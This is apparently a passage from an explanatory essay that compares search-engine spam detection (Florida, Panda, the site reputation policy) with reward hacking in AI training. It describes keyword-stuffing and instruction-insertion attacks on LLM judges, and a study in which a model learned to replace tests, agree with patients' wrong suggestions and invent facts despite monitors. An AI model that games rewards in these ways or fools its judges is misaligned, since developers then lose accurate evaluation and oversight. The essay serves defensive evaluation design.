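
| Theory | Evidence for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Google filtered out heavily optimised pages | Many such pages vanished | Others stayed in the top ten, and some pages with no optimisation vanished |
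| Google removed shops from searches on which it could sell advertising | Informational pages replaced many shops | Some advertisers lost their places and some non-advertisers kept theirs |
| Google reordered results by the links between them | Google had patented such a method that year | The method rearranges pages, but Florida removed them |
| Google began matching related words, such as "drink" and "drinking" | Google's website said so | This does not explain the effect of the made-up word |
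| Google ranked pages by links from expert pages on the subject | Such pages tend to link to information, and the method does not work for every search | Nobody outside Google could confirm it |

The evidence against the advertising theory comes partly from Search Engine Watch, which also reports that Google flatly denied it.

Craven preferred the last explanation, though he called it a theory. He had compared up to 1,000 results for several searches, with and without the made-up word. In some cases more than 80% of the pages were different, and one page had moved from below 800th place to first. He reasoned that a filter could remove pages but could not make a page overtake others that the filter had left in. This is a good argument against a filter that only deletes pages, but a weaker one against a penalty that lowers some pages more than others, which would also change their order. Google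 closed the loophole by December 22, according to WebWorkshop, so nobody could repeat the comparison.

Some circumstantial evidence suggested that Florida was a spam filter. Earlier in 2003, ClickZ's *GDS* had reported that Google engineer Matt Cutts said the company was preparing new spam-filtering systems, but it had not said that Florida was one of them. Roger Montti, looking back in Search Engine Journal's *Google Florida*, thinks the update was an early attempt to find spam through link statistics, such as how many of a page's links contain keywords. He bases this on the timing of published research and notes that Google has never disclosed what Florida was. Keyword stuffing may therefore have been the main target, one of several targets or only incidental.

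### The complaints of honest merchants

The update came just before the Christmas shopping season. StepForth wrote that property, travel and search placement sites suffered especially badly, and that many of those affected had followed Google's published rules. It thought Google had punished whole sectors because some firms in them marketed aggressively. Search Engine Journal says the false positives put many small retailers out of business overnight.

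Google's public comments were general. Its vice president of engineering, Wayne Rosing, told reporters the changes had brought "a significant quality improvement for our users", a remark repeated in Search Engine Roundtable's *Forbes Quotes Google's Rosing on Florida Update* (2003). At a conference in Chicago that December, the Google scientist Craig Nevill-Manning apologised for "the roller coaster" and said the company knew such changes affected people's livelihoods. ClickZ's *Google Dance Syndrome Strikes Again, Part 3* told merchants it was foolish to count on free traffic from any search engine.

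The number of complaints that came from honest owners is unknown. Merchants who had stuffed their pages had as much reason to complain as those who had not, and one forum member said his missing page had a keyword density of around 20%. Another thought the results for "jewelry" had improved drastically because a group of spam pages had gone. Complaints also came mainly from people who had lost rank. After an earlier ranking change at the end of September 2002, Search Engine Watch had received one reader complaint, from a website owner, and none from people who only searched.

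Still, Google evidently accepted that some honest sites had suffered. Cutts asked for examples of false positives, and according to Search Engine Journal, rankings settled only in January or February 2004, after Google had sorted through the examples and the Christmas season had ended. Google might have caught the problem before launch by testing on honest pages from the sectors where spam was most common. An AI developer can similarly test a detector on honest outputs that resemble gaming, such as a correct answer that happens to be long and full of headings.

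### Evaluator stress tests

AI developers can look for traces in a model's outputs in the same way, by counting headings, stock phrases or unusual words. The evaluator stress test instead changes the form of an output while keeping its content the same, scores it again and compares the two scores. If the score falls sharply, the original score depended on form.

In the lamp advertisement, for example, deleting the 25 copies of "tortoise" at the bottom takes nothing away from the reader, but it lowers the score under the simple frequency rule from 20% to zero. Deleting the word from the tortoise guide would also lower its score to zero, but it would leave broken sentences and a less useful page. That comparison would be unfair, so the procedure includes an audit to check that each change preserves the meaning.

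With a language model, the change might be to remove bold type and headings from its answers. Suppose training raises a model's average score with an LLM judge from 6 to 8, but the gain shrinks to half a point when both the old and new answers are scored as plain text. Formatting then accounts for three quarters of the improvement. In a simulated environment, a model may learn to exploit errors in the simulation's physics. The equivalent test is to alter the physics slightly and see whether the behaviour still earns its reward.

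The test's developers tried it in both settings and compared its verdicts with labels that people had assigned.

| Setting | Labelled data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (15 environments, 5 algorithms) | 2,156 episodes | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models (4 tasks, 2 judges) | 1,200 outputs | 74.2% | 78.6% |

For language models, about a quarter of the flagged outputs were honest, and the test missed about a fifth of the gamed ones. The boosted trees did better on web pages, but the data are too different for a fair comparison. The developers report that warning signs appeared before the quality of the outputs declined, which would give someone time to stop a training run. When they acted on the test's findings, reward hacking in the reinforcement learning tasks fell by 54.6%, and the rate at which people preferred the language model's outputs rose by 8.3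 percentage points.

This method improves on text features because it counts repetition or formatting against an output only if the score depends on it. A long answer full of headings would pass if its score stayed the same without them. However, someone has to score every output at least twice and check that the altered version still means the same.

### Gaming that the builders have not seen

A stress test can only reveal a dependence on features that somebody thought to change. For example, a test that removes only headings and bold type will pass a model that has learned to flatter the judge. The stress test's developers found that tracking whether the score and true quality still rise together carried over directly from simulated environments to language models, but they had to redesign the alterations for each setting.

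OpenAI's goblins illustrate the same difficulty. The company's first check found "goblin" and "gremlin", and a detector built from those two words would have missed the other creatures that turned up later.

The recall figures hide this weakness because Ntoulas and colleagues measured only the share of already recognised spam that their trees found. If a page fooled the person labelling it, it counted as honest, and the trees learned to treat similar pages as honest too. Testing on a tenth of the sample at a time did not fix this, since every page came from the same crawl in August 2004. The recall of 86.2% is therefore little evidence of how well the trees would catch tricks that site owners invented later.

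The researchers expected their results to get worse. They warned that spammers could easily fool some of the measures, for example by adding common words to meaningless text, though fooling all of them at once would be harder. They suggested running these fast tests first, then using slower methods such as link analysis on the pages that got through. They considered an imperfect detector good enough if it made spam more expensive to produce than genuine content.

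That hope depended on convincing text being hard to produce in bulk. In 2004 a site owner who wanted thousands of pages had to copy them or generate them crudely, and both methods left traces. Language models can now write fluent pages with short titles, ordinary words and little repetition, even when the pages contain nothing useful. Such a page could pass every test in the decision tree even if its owner didn't know about the tree.

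## Using a learned judge of quality and testing it with stuffed text

Fluent pages with little substance were common long before language models could write them. In the late 2000s, companies called content farms paid freelancers to write huge numbers of articles on whatever people were searching for, and earned money from the ads around them. Because people wrote these articles, most probably had normal grammar and little repetition, so a detector for traces of keyword stuffing would have missed them.

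Google responded in 2011 with Panda, a change to its rankings that relied on a learned judge of quality. People rated websites, and a program learned to predict their ratings. Reward models and LLM judges also imitate human judgements, so they should be harder to game than a word count, but researchers have found that keyword stuffing can still raise the scores that some LLM judges give.

### Panda's target

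In the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes that became a court exhibit, Hyung-Jin Kim recalled that content farms paid students 50 cents per article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. He started Google's page quality team in about 2008 because of them. Search Engine Land's *Lookback* names Demand Media, the owner of eHow, as the classic example of a content farm, and adds that the problem grew after Google began indexing new pages faster.

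Panda was therefore not aimed at keyword stuffing as such. WNYC Studios interviewed Matt Cutts the week Panda launched and asked him for examples of tricks. He began with white text on a white background, and content farms came up afterwards as a separate subject.

Content farms wrote for keywords but spread them over many pages. A farm might publish three articles titled "What to feed a tortoise", "Best food for tortoises" and "Tortoise feeding tips", each of which reads normally but repeats the others. Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) includes the question of whether a site has overlapping articles on the same topic "with slightly different keyword variations".

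### How Panda judged a site

Google withheld the signals that Panda used, but the general method is known. According to a January 2013 version of Wikipedia's *Google Panda*, testers first rated thousands of websites on design, trustworthiness, speed and whether they would return to the site. The article cites a post by a search marketing consultant for this, so the details may not be exact.

Google's guidance, published that May, lists 23 questions about quality, including whether a reader would trust the article, give the site a credit card number, or expect to see the article in a printed magazine. Google said its engineers asked themselves these questions when writing algorithms, so the raters may not have answered the same ones.

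The second step was to fit a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to the ratings, to find measurable features that separated the sites people liked from those they disliked. According to Kim's account, which does not mention Panda, Google engineers build most signals by performing a regression on data such as page content, user clicks and raters' labels. This means finding the curve that best predicts one quantity from others. They often use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1.

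Suppose the only feature were the number of advertisements on a page, a, and the fitted curve were

probability that a rater trusts the page = 1 / (1 + e^(a − 4)).

A page with two advertisements would get 88%, one with four would get 50%, and one with six would get 12%. A real classifier would combine many features, but like this one, it could score millions of sites that no rater has seen.

The example also shows why a learned judge is still a proxy metric. An owner who removes four of six advertisements raises the score from 12% to 88% without making the article more accurate. Raters might not trust the changed page, but the program scores it without collecting new ratings from them.

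Third, Google applied the judgement to whole sites. It warned that low-quality content on one part of a site could lower the rankings of the rest. Gary Illyes of Google told Search Engine Land in 2016 that Panda measured a site's quality from the vast majority of its pages, then adjusted the ranking of individual pages accordingly.

This changed the economics of bulk publishing. If a search engine scores each page separately, a content farm can add 10,000 weak articles and lose nothing when 9,000 of them fail to rank, but with a site-wide score those failures count against the other 1,000.

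A site-wide score also hurts good pages on weak sites. Google advised owners to improve or merge their weak pages, remove them, or move them to another domain. Some owners deleted so much that Google later changed its advice, and in 2017 Illyes said removing pages did not help with Panda.

### What Google checked before launch

Panda launched in the United States on February 23 and 24, 2011. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, which is a measure of searches whose results changed rather than sites that lost rank. Amit Singhal, the head of Google search, told *Wired* that it was named after an engineer called Panda, who had made the breakthrough a few months earlier.

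Google also checked the new ranking against the opinions of people who were not its raters. The week before, it had released a Chrome extension that let users block sites from their search results. Panda did not use this data, but it addressed 84% of the several dozen sites that users had blocked most often.

This was a good but limited held-out check. It measured something like recall on the most disliked sites, and it could not show how many good sites Panda had demoted by mistake. An AI developer could make the same comparison by checking whether a reward model gives low scores to the answers users complain about most.

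When Google (2011) extended Panda to all English-language searches in April, it also began to use the blocking data in some "high-confidence situations". The additional signals affected about 2% of US queries. They may well have improved the results, but a high match between Panda and the most-blocked sites would then have been weaker evidence for Panda, because the blocks had helped produce the ranking.

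Despite the 84% figure, there were conspicuous misses. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, reported figures from Sistrix, which tracks sites' visibility in search results. Mahalo, a content farm, had fallen, but eHow had risen from 270 to 310 on Sistrix's index, even though its owner, Demand Media, was the best-known content farm company. The April update did affect eHow. Search Engine Land's coverage at the time cited an estimate from the measurement firm Hitwise of a 40% impact on Demand Media's sites, though Demand Media called the reported effect on eHow "significantly overstated".

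### Copies that outranked originals

Some publishers complained that sites that copied their articles now outranked them. After the April update, the technology site Ubergizmo (2011) could not find many of its own posts by searching Google for their titles or for phrases from them. Sites that had stolen the posts appeared instead. Search Engine Roundtable reported many such cases and noted that the problem was older than Panda but had become worse for some owners. Cutts acknowledged in a video that a copy could outrank an original.

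A site-wide quality score could rank a copied article above the original. Suppose the two articles have the same words and so get the same relevance score. If the classifier gives the original's site a quality score of 0.6 and the copier's site 0.7, the copy ranks first. Google wanted to reward originality, among other things, but a program can't determine from the words alone which site published first.

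Nobody published a count of these cases, and the people reporting them were site owners who had lost traffic. Their reports are still better evidence than most complaints about rankings, because owners can misjudge a site's quality but are unlikely to be wrong about whether they wrote an article.

In January, shortly before Panda, Google tried to deal with copying through a change that affected about 2% of queries. It was still collecting examples in August. Search Engine Watch's *Google Losing War With Scraper Sites, Asks For Help* (2011) quotes Cutts as saying "We need datapoints for testing" when he asked the public to report copied blogs.

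Cutts had said at a conference in March that Panda was not 100% perfect and that Google made no manual exceptions to it, according to Search Engine Land's *Lessons Learned at SMX West*. Google corrected Panda by revising the algorithm or running it again, and Search Engine Land lists 28 such releases up to July 2015. Panda became part of the main ranking system that year, and Coati later replaced it. For spam in the narrower sense, Google has used SpamBrain, a machine-learning detector, since 2018. Kim said in 2025 that people still complained most about page quality, and that AI was making the problem worse.

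### Testing LLM judges with nonsense

Panda's classifier worked from measurable features of sites. An LLM judge processes the text itself, so it ought to do better with stuffed pages. A person who read the lamp advertisement with 25 extra mentions of tortoises would see at once that it contained no advice on tortoises, and a judge that imitates people well should score it as low as a person would.

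The best tests of learned judges on stuffed text come from search research. To compare search systems, researchers need to know which passages answer which queries. Human assessors used to decide this, but language models now do some of the work. Search engines once did the same job by counting words.

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, compared nine models with assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and a smaller and a larger one each from Anthropic (Claude 3), Cohere (Command-R) and Meta (Llama 3). They labelled 4,222 passages for 129 queries on a four-point scale:

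| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The passage has nothing to do with the query |
| 1 | It seems related but does not answer the query |
| 2 | It has some answer, perhaps unclear or hidden among other material |
| 3 | It is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer |

The researchers tried three prompts. A basic prompt gave the scale and asked only for a number. A "rationale" prompt also asked for an explanation, and a "utility" prompt asked the model to consider what the searcher wanted and how trustworthy the page was.

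Several of the larger models agreed with the assessors about as well as human assessors had agreed with each other in earlier studies, but most scored passages too generously. With scores of 2 and 3 counted as relevant, the assessors rated 33% of passages relevant, while GPT-4 with the basic prompt rated 53% relevant. The assessors agreed with 92% of GPT-4's "not relevant" judgments but only 56% of its "relevant" ones.

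The passages that GPT-4 accepted by mistake contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. This pattern held for all nine models, but it doesn't prove that the words caused the mistakes, since a passage that shares words with a query is often about a similar subject.

Alaofi and colleagues therefore added query words to two sorts of text that deserved a score of 0. The first was nonsense passages of 100 words drawn at random from a large collection of American English, with a new passage for each of 53 queries. The second was real passages that both the assessors and the model under test had judged not relevant, 50 for each combination of model and prompt. They inserted either the whole query at a random position or each of its words separately at random positions.

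For the query "do tortoises hibernate", a 100-word nonsense passage might begin "county the of window do tortoises hibernate spoke eleven". If the query words were scattered instead, "do", "tortoises" and "hibernate" would appear in different places in the passage.

Since every passage deserved a 0, the error was simply the score. The researchers averaged it into a mean absolute error. If a judge gives ten passages two 3s, three 1s and five 0s, the error is

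(2 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.9.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave a perfect 3 to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query, or roughly 14 of 53. The sample is small, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but any perfect score for random words is alarming. Scattered query words fooled GPT-4 less often than the whole query did, and the other two prompts also reduced the problem.

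GPT-4 scored the real passages above 0 more often than the nonsense, but those scores were usually only 1. Averaged over the prompts, all the models made larger errors on real passages than on nonsense. This makes sense because search systems had returned these passages for the queries. When someone asks about tortoise hibernation, an advertisement for tortoise lamps is harder to reject than random words.

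Most of the models were fooled to some degree, but GPT-4o did well, particularly on the nonsense passages. GPT-4 made more mistakes when those passages were longer, but length had no consistent effect on the other models.

The researchers also tried placing a false statement before the text, saying that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. This worked less well than keywords. All the larger models except Command-R+ gave nonsense with this statement a score of 0 every time.

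A developer who had checked only whether a judge agreed with people could have missed the weakness. Combinations of model and prompt that agreed more with the assessors generally made fewer errors on stuffed text (the correlation between agreement and error was −0.68). But the basic prompt did well on agreement and badly on stuffed text. Few ordinary passages consist of random words with a query in the middle, so mistakes on such passages barely affect an average over ordinary ones.

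### Judges that resisted keywords

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, found the problem much less serious. They tested a slightly later version of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, using a prompt from Alaofi and colleagues. They inserted the query or its main words at the start, middle or end of randomly chosen real passages and strings of scrambled words, sometimes repeating the insertion two or three times.

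GPT-4o gave a perfect score to at most 0.2% of the stuffed passages in any of these tests, and a score of 2 or more to at most 1%. Llama-3.1 gave a score of 2 or more to at most 5.4%, except when the keywords came at the end of scrambled words, where the share was 22.3%. Tamber and Lin call this result odd and do not explain it. A developer who tested insertions only at the start, where the share was 1.2%, would have missed it.

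Repetition still worked on other kinds of search model in the same study. Embedding models turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and rank passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. One of them, BGE-base, ranked a passage of scrambled words first among more than 8 million passages in 2.3% of trials when it contained the query once, and in 43.5% when it contained the query three times. Stuffing may therefore still help a site appear in AI-generated search answers if an embedding model chooses which pages the language model receives.

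The judges had a different weakness. Tamber and Lin took passages that answered the query and put a random, unrelated sentence at the start. GPT-4o still gave 53.2% of them a perfect score, and nearly all of them at least a 2. The scale allows a 2 for an answer hidden among other material, so those scores may be correct. The perfect scores are harder to defend, since a passage that opens with something unrelated is not wholly dedicated to the query. A model graded this way could add irrelevant or unwanted material to a good answer without losing marks.

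### Inflated scores in 2026

Two studies from 2026 found that keywords still affected newer open models, though by very different amounts. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. On one of two collections, using the four-point scale, the models scored between 47% and 62% of passages higher than human assessors had, and between 8% and 12% lower. The models' stated probabilities were almost as high for wrong labels as for right ones, so they didn't help identify the mistakes.

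Yu and colleagues then separated the effect of a query's words from the effect of its meaning. They took passages that both people and the model had labelled not relevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version began with a sentence that answered the question without using its words, stating that these orange fish get bigger throughout their lives. Another began with a sentence that used the words without answering the question, stating that "goldfish" and "grow" were "shown together as an example of word grouping". The last version added only the query itself.

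A judge that scored by meaning would raise its score for the first sentence and ignore the other two. Qwen came fairly close, mostly giving a 0 when the words appeared without an answer. Gemma gave the empty sentence about as much credit as the real answer. When the researchers inserted the query itself, Gemma gave most of the passages a perfect score, while Mistral and Qwen were relatively hard to fool.

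The researchers also had another model rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Shorter versions consistently scored lower, and longer versions of poor passages scored higher. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference to the scores.

In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted query phrases in eight languages, including Arabic, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. They measured how often each of two larger open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, rated a passage as more relevant than people did.

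| Model | False positives without insertion | With query phrases, by language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 25% to 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 30% to 38% |

Elsewhere the paper gives lower starting rates, 19% and 23%, which would make the increases larger. English phrases had the most effect on Qwen3-32B, but Vietnamese phrases had the most effect on GPT-OSS-20B, so a filter that looked only for the query's English words would not be enough. Filters that used a language model to clean the text reduced the problem, but they could still fail against reworded queries and distracting passages.

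Inserting English instructions raised GPT-OSS-20B's false positives to 69%, far more than inserting query phrases did. Alaofi and colleagues had found the reverse for most of their larger models. The two studies used different instructions, so the result may depend on the wording as much as on the model.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the models, the passages and what the researchers counted as a mistake.

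| Study | Judges | Text before the insertion | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaofi and colleagues | Nine models, from small ones to GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Random words, or passages that a search had returned | Average score, where 0 is correct |
| Tamber and Lin | GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B | Random passages or scrambled words | Share scoring 3, and share scoring 2 or more |
| Yu and colleagues | Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Passages already labelled not relevant | Share receiving each score |
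| Vo and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B | Passages with human labels | Share rated above the human label |

The choice of model explains the largest difference between the two studies' results. The 26% figure is for GPT-4, which Tamber and Lin did not test. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and in both it resisted keywords well. The prompt is a less likely explanation, because Tamber and Lin took theirs from the earlier study.

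The choice of passages also affects the results. A random passage is usually about a different subject from the query, whereas one retrieved by a search may be on the right subject but fail to answer the query. Alaofi and colleagues found larger errors on retrieved passages, which Tamber and Lin did not use in their keyword tests. Tamber and Lin also counted only scores of 2 or more, so their results would not show a rise from 0 to 1, which was GPT-4's most common mistake on real passages.

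Larger models can still be fooled. Gemma, with 4 billion parameters, was much easier to fool than Qwen with 8 billion, but Vo and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 still made more mistakes when the text contained query phrases. They used different passages and a different measure, so their results do not show that the larger Qwen was worse than the smaller one.

None of the four studies included the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may ignore stuffed keywords altogether, but developers often use smaller, cheaper models as judges because a training run can require millions of scores. The studies measured relevance to a search query, so a judge that grades essays or advice against a rubric may behave differently. Anyone who relies on a model as a judge should test the exact model and prompt they use.

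### A stuffing test for an LLM judge

The test needs no access to the judge's internals. The tester scores an answer, adds words from the rubric without adding any content, and scores it again. The evaluator stress test described earlier changes an answer's form while keeping its content. This test checks whether the judge gives credit for the vocabulary of a good answer.

Suppose a learned judge uses a rubric to check whether an answer gives evidence, considers counterarguments and admits uncertainty. Scoring four versions of each answer is better than making a single before-and-after comparison, which could mislead because any added sentence also makes the answer longer.

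| Version | Sentence added | What a good judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Give the starting score |
| Filler | "The words window, bicycle and harvest appear here as a list of terms." | Keep the score the same or lower it |
| Stuffed | "The words evidence, counterargument and uncertainty appear here as a list of terms." | Give the same score as for the filler |
| Improved | A sentence giving real evidence for the answer's main claim, without using the word "evidence" | Raise the score |

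The stuffed and filler sentences have the same form and nearly the same length, so the difference between their scores mostly reflects the rubric words. The filler version also tests for the weakness that Tamber and Lin found. If it scores as high as the original, the judge is not penalizing irrelevant material. The improved version, which follows the design of Yu and colleagues, tests whether the judge seems to resist stuffing only because it gives nearly everything the same score.

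Suppose the judge scores 100 answers from 0 to 10, and the averages are 4.1 for the originals, 4.0 with filler added, 4.9 with rubric words added and 5.2 with real evidence added. Compared with filler, the rubric words raise the average by 0.9 points and the evidence raises it by 1.2. A model in training could therefore get three quarters of the reward for finding evidence just by mentioning it.

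Chance might explain a small difference. An evaluator can check this by subtracting each answer's filler score from its stuffed score and calculating the standard deviation of the 100 differences, which measures how much they vary. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the standard error of the average difference is 2/√100, or 0.2 points. The average difference of 0.9 is then 4.5 times the standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Scoring some of the originals twice will also show how much the judge's scores vary when the text is unchanged.

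The test should record the largest rises and how many answers cross the pass mark, as well as the average rise. If stuffing lifts 10 answers by 9 points each and leaves the other 90 unchanged, the average rise is the same 0.9, but the danger in training is greater because reinforcement learning would favour whatever those 10 answers had in common.

The sample should include weak answers that are on the right subject. Random nonsense is too easy for many judges, and excellent answers have little room to rise. It should also vary the stuffing in the ways that made a difference in the experiments:

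- Copy a whole line of the rubric into the answer, since whole queries were more effective than scattered words.
- Put the added text at the start, in the middle and at the end.
- Reword the rubric's terms, and translate them if the judge will see answers in more than one language.

If stuffing raises the scores, the easiest thing to change is the prompt. Asking GPT-4 for an explanation, or for a judgement of usefulness, made it harder to fool with nonsense, though the explanations cost more to generate. The next option is to switch to a different model. Either change calls for a new test, as does any update from the judge's supplier, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave very different results with the same prompts.

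## Setting the penalty

Once a detector or judge is good enough to use, whoever runs the score has to decide what happens to the items it flags. A mild penalty may leave gaming worthwhile. A severe one discourages gaming more, but it also applies to items flagged by mistake.

### What search engines do to flagged pages

A search engine's mildest response to keyword stuffing is to rank the page as if the extra keywords weren't there, as Google does with those in the keywords meta tag. It can also demote the page or remove it from the results, and Google's current spam policies allow both for sites that break the rules. Google finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, with human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action.

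When Google takes manual action against a site, it notifies the owner through Search Console, its service for site owners. The owner can submit a reconsideration request after fixing the problem, or to dispute that there was one. If the owner keeps trying to get around the rules, Google may remove more sections of the site from search results and bar the site from features such as Top Stories.

Ignoring a trick does little to deter it. Suppose the lamp advertisement would score 10 on its merits and stuffing raises this to 15. If Google catches the stuffing half the time and ignores the repeated words, the seller averages 12.5 and never scores below 10. If Google instead demotes the page to 4 when it catches the stuffing, the average falls to 9.5, and the seller does better by not stuffing. But if Google mistook the shoe shop's category page for stuffing, a demotion to 4 would harm the shop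 far more than ignoring a few repeated words would.

### The dispute over Google's site reputation policy

Google faced this trade-off in Europe over a policy it introduced in March 2024. The policy covers parasite SEO, in which outside companies publish material on an established website mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to carry its content. This can work because Google generally presumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its site, an assumption similar to the one behind Panda.

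About a week after reporting the first manual actions, Search Engine Roundtable wrote that Google had lifted some of them. The sites' owners had deleted their coupon sections or hidden them from search engines, then asked Google to reconsider.

Publishers complained that the policy caught the wrong sites. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income for news organisations, and that a manual action could remove one from search almost overnight. According to the trade publication The Current, the German media company ActMeraki complained in April 2025, and European publishers' groups raised similar concerns.

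The European Commission announced an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy on November 13, 2025 (Berry, 2025, *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*). It acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest technology platforms and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission was concerned that the policy affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise" their sites (quoted in JURIST, 2025, *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*). Google called the investigation misguided and said a German court had already dismissed a similar claim. The company argued that both its users and its systems were being misled into trusting paid material because of the site it appeared on.

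Much of this dispute was about what counts as gaming. Even if a reviewer correctly identified an article as paid content from an outside company, Google and the publisher would still disagree about whether demoting it was a false positive. Neither side reported in its statements how many honest publishers Google demoted, and nobody could count them without first settling the definition of gaming.

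Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reports that Google offered changes in May 2026 to avoid a fine. Google announced the result on August 28 in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since August 30, manual actions under this policy have not affected results shown in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the disputed section as separate from its host site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Manual actions still apply elsewhere, so the same page can rank much higher in Germany than in the United States.

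Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares the European remedy to withdrawing a subsidy. The affected section loses the benefit of its host's reputation, but Google does not demote it further. A mistake therefore does a publisher less harm, since a good coupon section can still rank well against other coupon pages. The remedy probably also deters less, because someone caught using another site's reputation loses only the advantage it gave them.

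Google also lifted its earlier penalties in the area and explained how its reviewers decide. They consider whether a section looks like the rest of the site, whether its quality matches, who takes responsibility for it and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google would probably accept a coupon section that the publisher helps to edit and links to from its home page. Outside Europe, it would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil on a business site if the text was copied from a marketplace and no menu linked to it. Site owners in the area can expect quicker and more detailed answers to reconsideration requests, and eligible sites can then go to mediation.

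Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed "the repeal of this policy", which he said had unfairly penalised publishers. He said the Commission would monitor the new policy, but did not announce a formal end to the investigation. Google still argues that applying the law too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

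Publishers could complain when they thought Google had penalized them wrongly, but an AI model in training has no way to appeal a penalty. Its developer therefore has to look for false positives, for instance by reading a random sample of the flagged outputs.

### When gaming still pays

Whether a penalty makes gaming unprofitable depends on five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Reward for gaming that the detector misses |
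| H | Average reward for honest work, before any penalty |
| P | Penalty for a flagged item |
| q | Recall, the share of gamed items that the detector flags |
| f | False positive rate, the share of honest items that it flags |

Gaming earns G − qP on average, and honest work earns H − fP. Gaming therefore pays when

q < f + (G − H)/P.

The right-hand side is the break-even recall. Each extra percentage point of false positives raises it by one point, because penalising honest work makes gaming more attractive. A larger penalty lowers the break-even recall.

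Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide numbers for a real case. They trained a model on programming problems, with 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A loophole lets the model replace the tests with its own, so successful gaming earns the full 3.5 points. By the time gaming became common, the model was solving about 35% of the problems honestly, which gives

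H = 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55.

The penalty was equal to the reward for passing the tests, or 3 points. With a detector that is right 90% of the time about both gamed and honest answers, the averages are

gaming: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest work: 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Wong and colleagues give these figures, which favour honest work. The break-even recall is 0.1 + (3.5 − 1.55)/3, or 75%.

Changing only the penalty has a large effect:

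| Penalty | Break-even recall |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 140% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 42.5% |

With a penalty of 1.5, gaming would benefit the model even if the detector caught every case. If the penalty were 6, the detector could miss more than half the gaming and still remove that benefit. In the formula, a heavy penalty can therefore make up for a poor detector, but the formula treats q and f as fixed, and training can change both. A heavier penalty increases what a model gains by producing outputs that escape it.

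### Three tasks that a model can game

Wong and colleagues tested penalties on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in three tasks. They did not tell the model to game the tasks or show it how.

| Task | What earns reward | How the model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Passing the tests, and code that compiles | Replace the tests |
| Medical advice | 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, or 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | Agree with the patient |
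| One-paragraph biographies | Number of facts, share of facts that are true, and quality of writing | Invent facts |

In the biography task, the researchers created the incentive to cheat by giving the number of facts twice its normal weight.

They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training problems. Each run lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and training made the answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely. In the programming task, a run counted as a failure if gamed answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the model's success rate fell to less than half of what it was before training.

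The first detectors were meant to resemble what a developer could build without knowing the loophole. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For the programming task, it was trained on examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance unrelated to replacing tests. The other was an LLM judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B, which was given a description of the scoring process and a general account of reward hacking.

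The model answered without writing out its reasoning first, so the judge saw only the answers. OpenAI had found in March 2025 that when signs of gaming in a model's written reasoning are penalised, the model can keep gaming but show less of it in its reasoning.

### Why the first detectors failed

With no detector, the model learned to game the programming task in all ten runs. With a penalty from the probe or the judge, it still ended up gaming the task in most runs. The penalties also hurt honest performance. After training, models trained against the judge were only slightly better at programming than before, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse.

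The detectors' scores before training help explain this. Wong and colleagues measured each detector's recall and false positive rate on programming answers set aside for the purpose. The last column below applies the break-even formula to those rates, with the same rewards and 3-point penalty as before.

| Detector | Recall | False positives | Break-even recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, usual setting | 51% | 9.6% | 75% |
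| Probe, strict setting | 13% | 0.8% | 66% |
| Probe, sensitive setting | 88% | 39.7% | 105% |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 69% |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67% | 4.2% | 69% |
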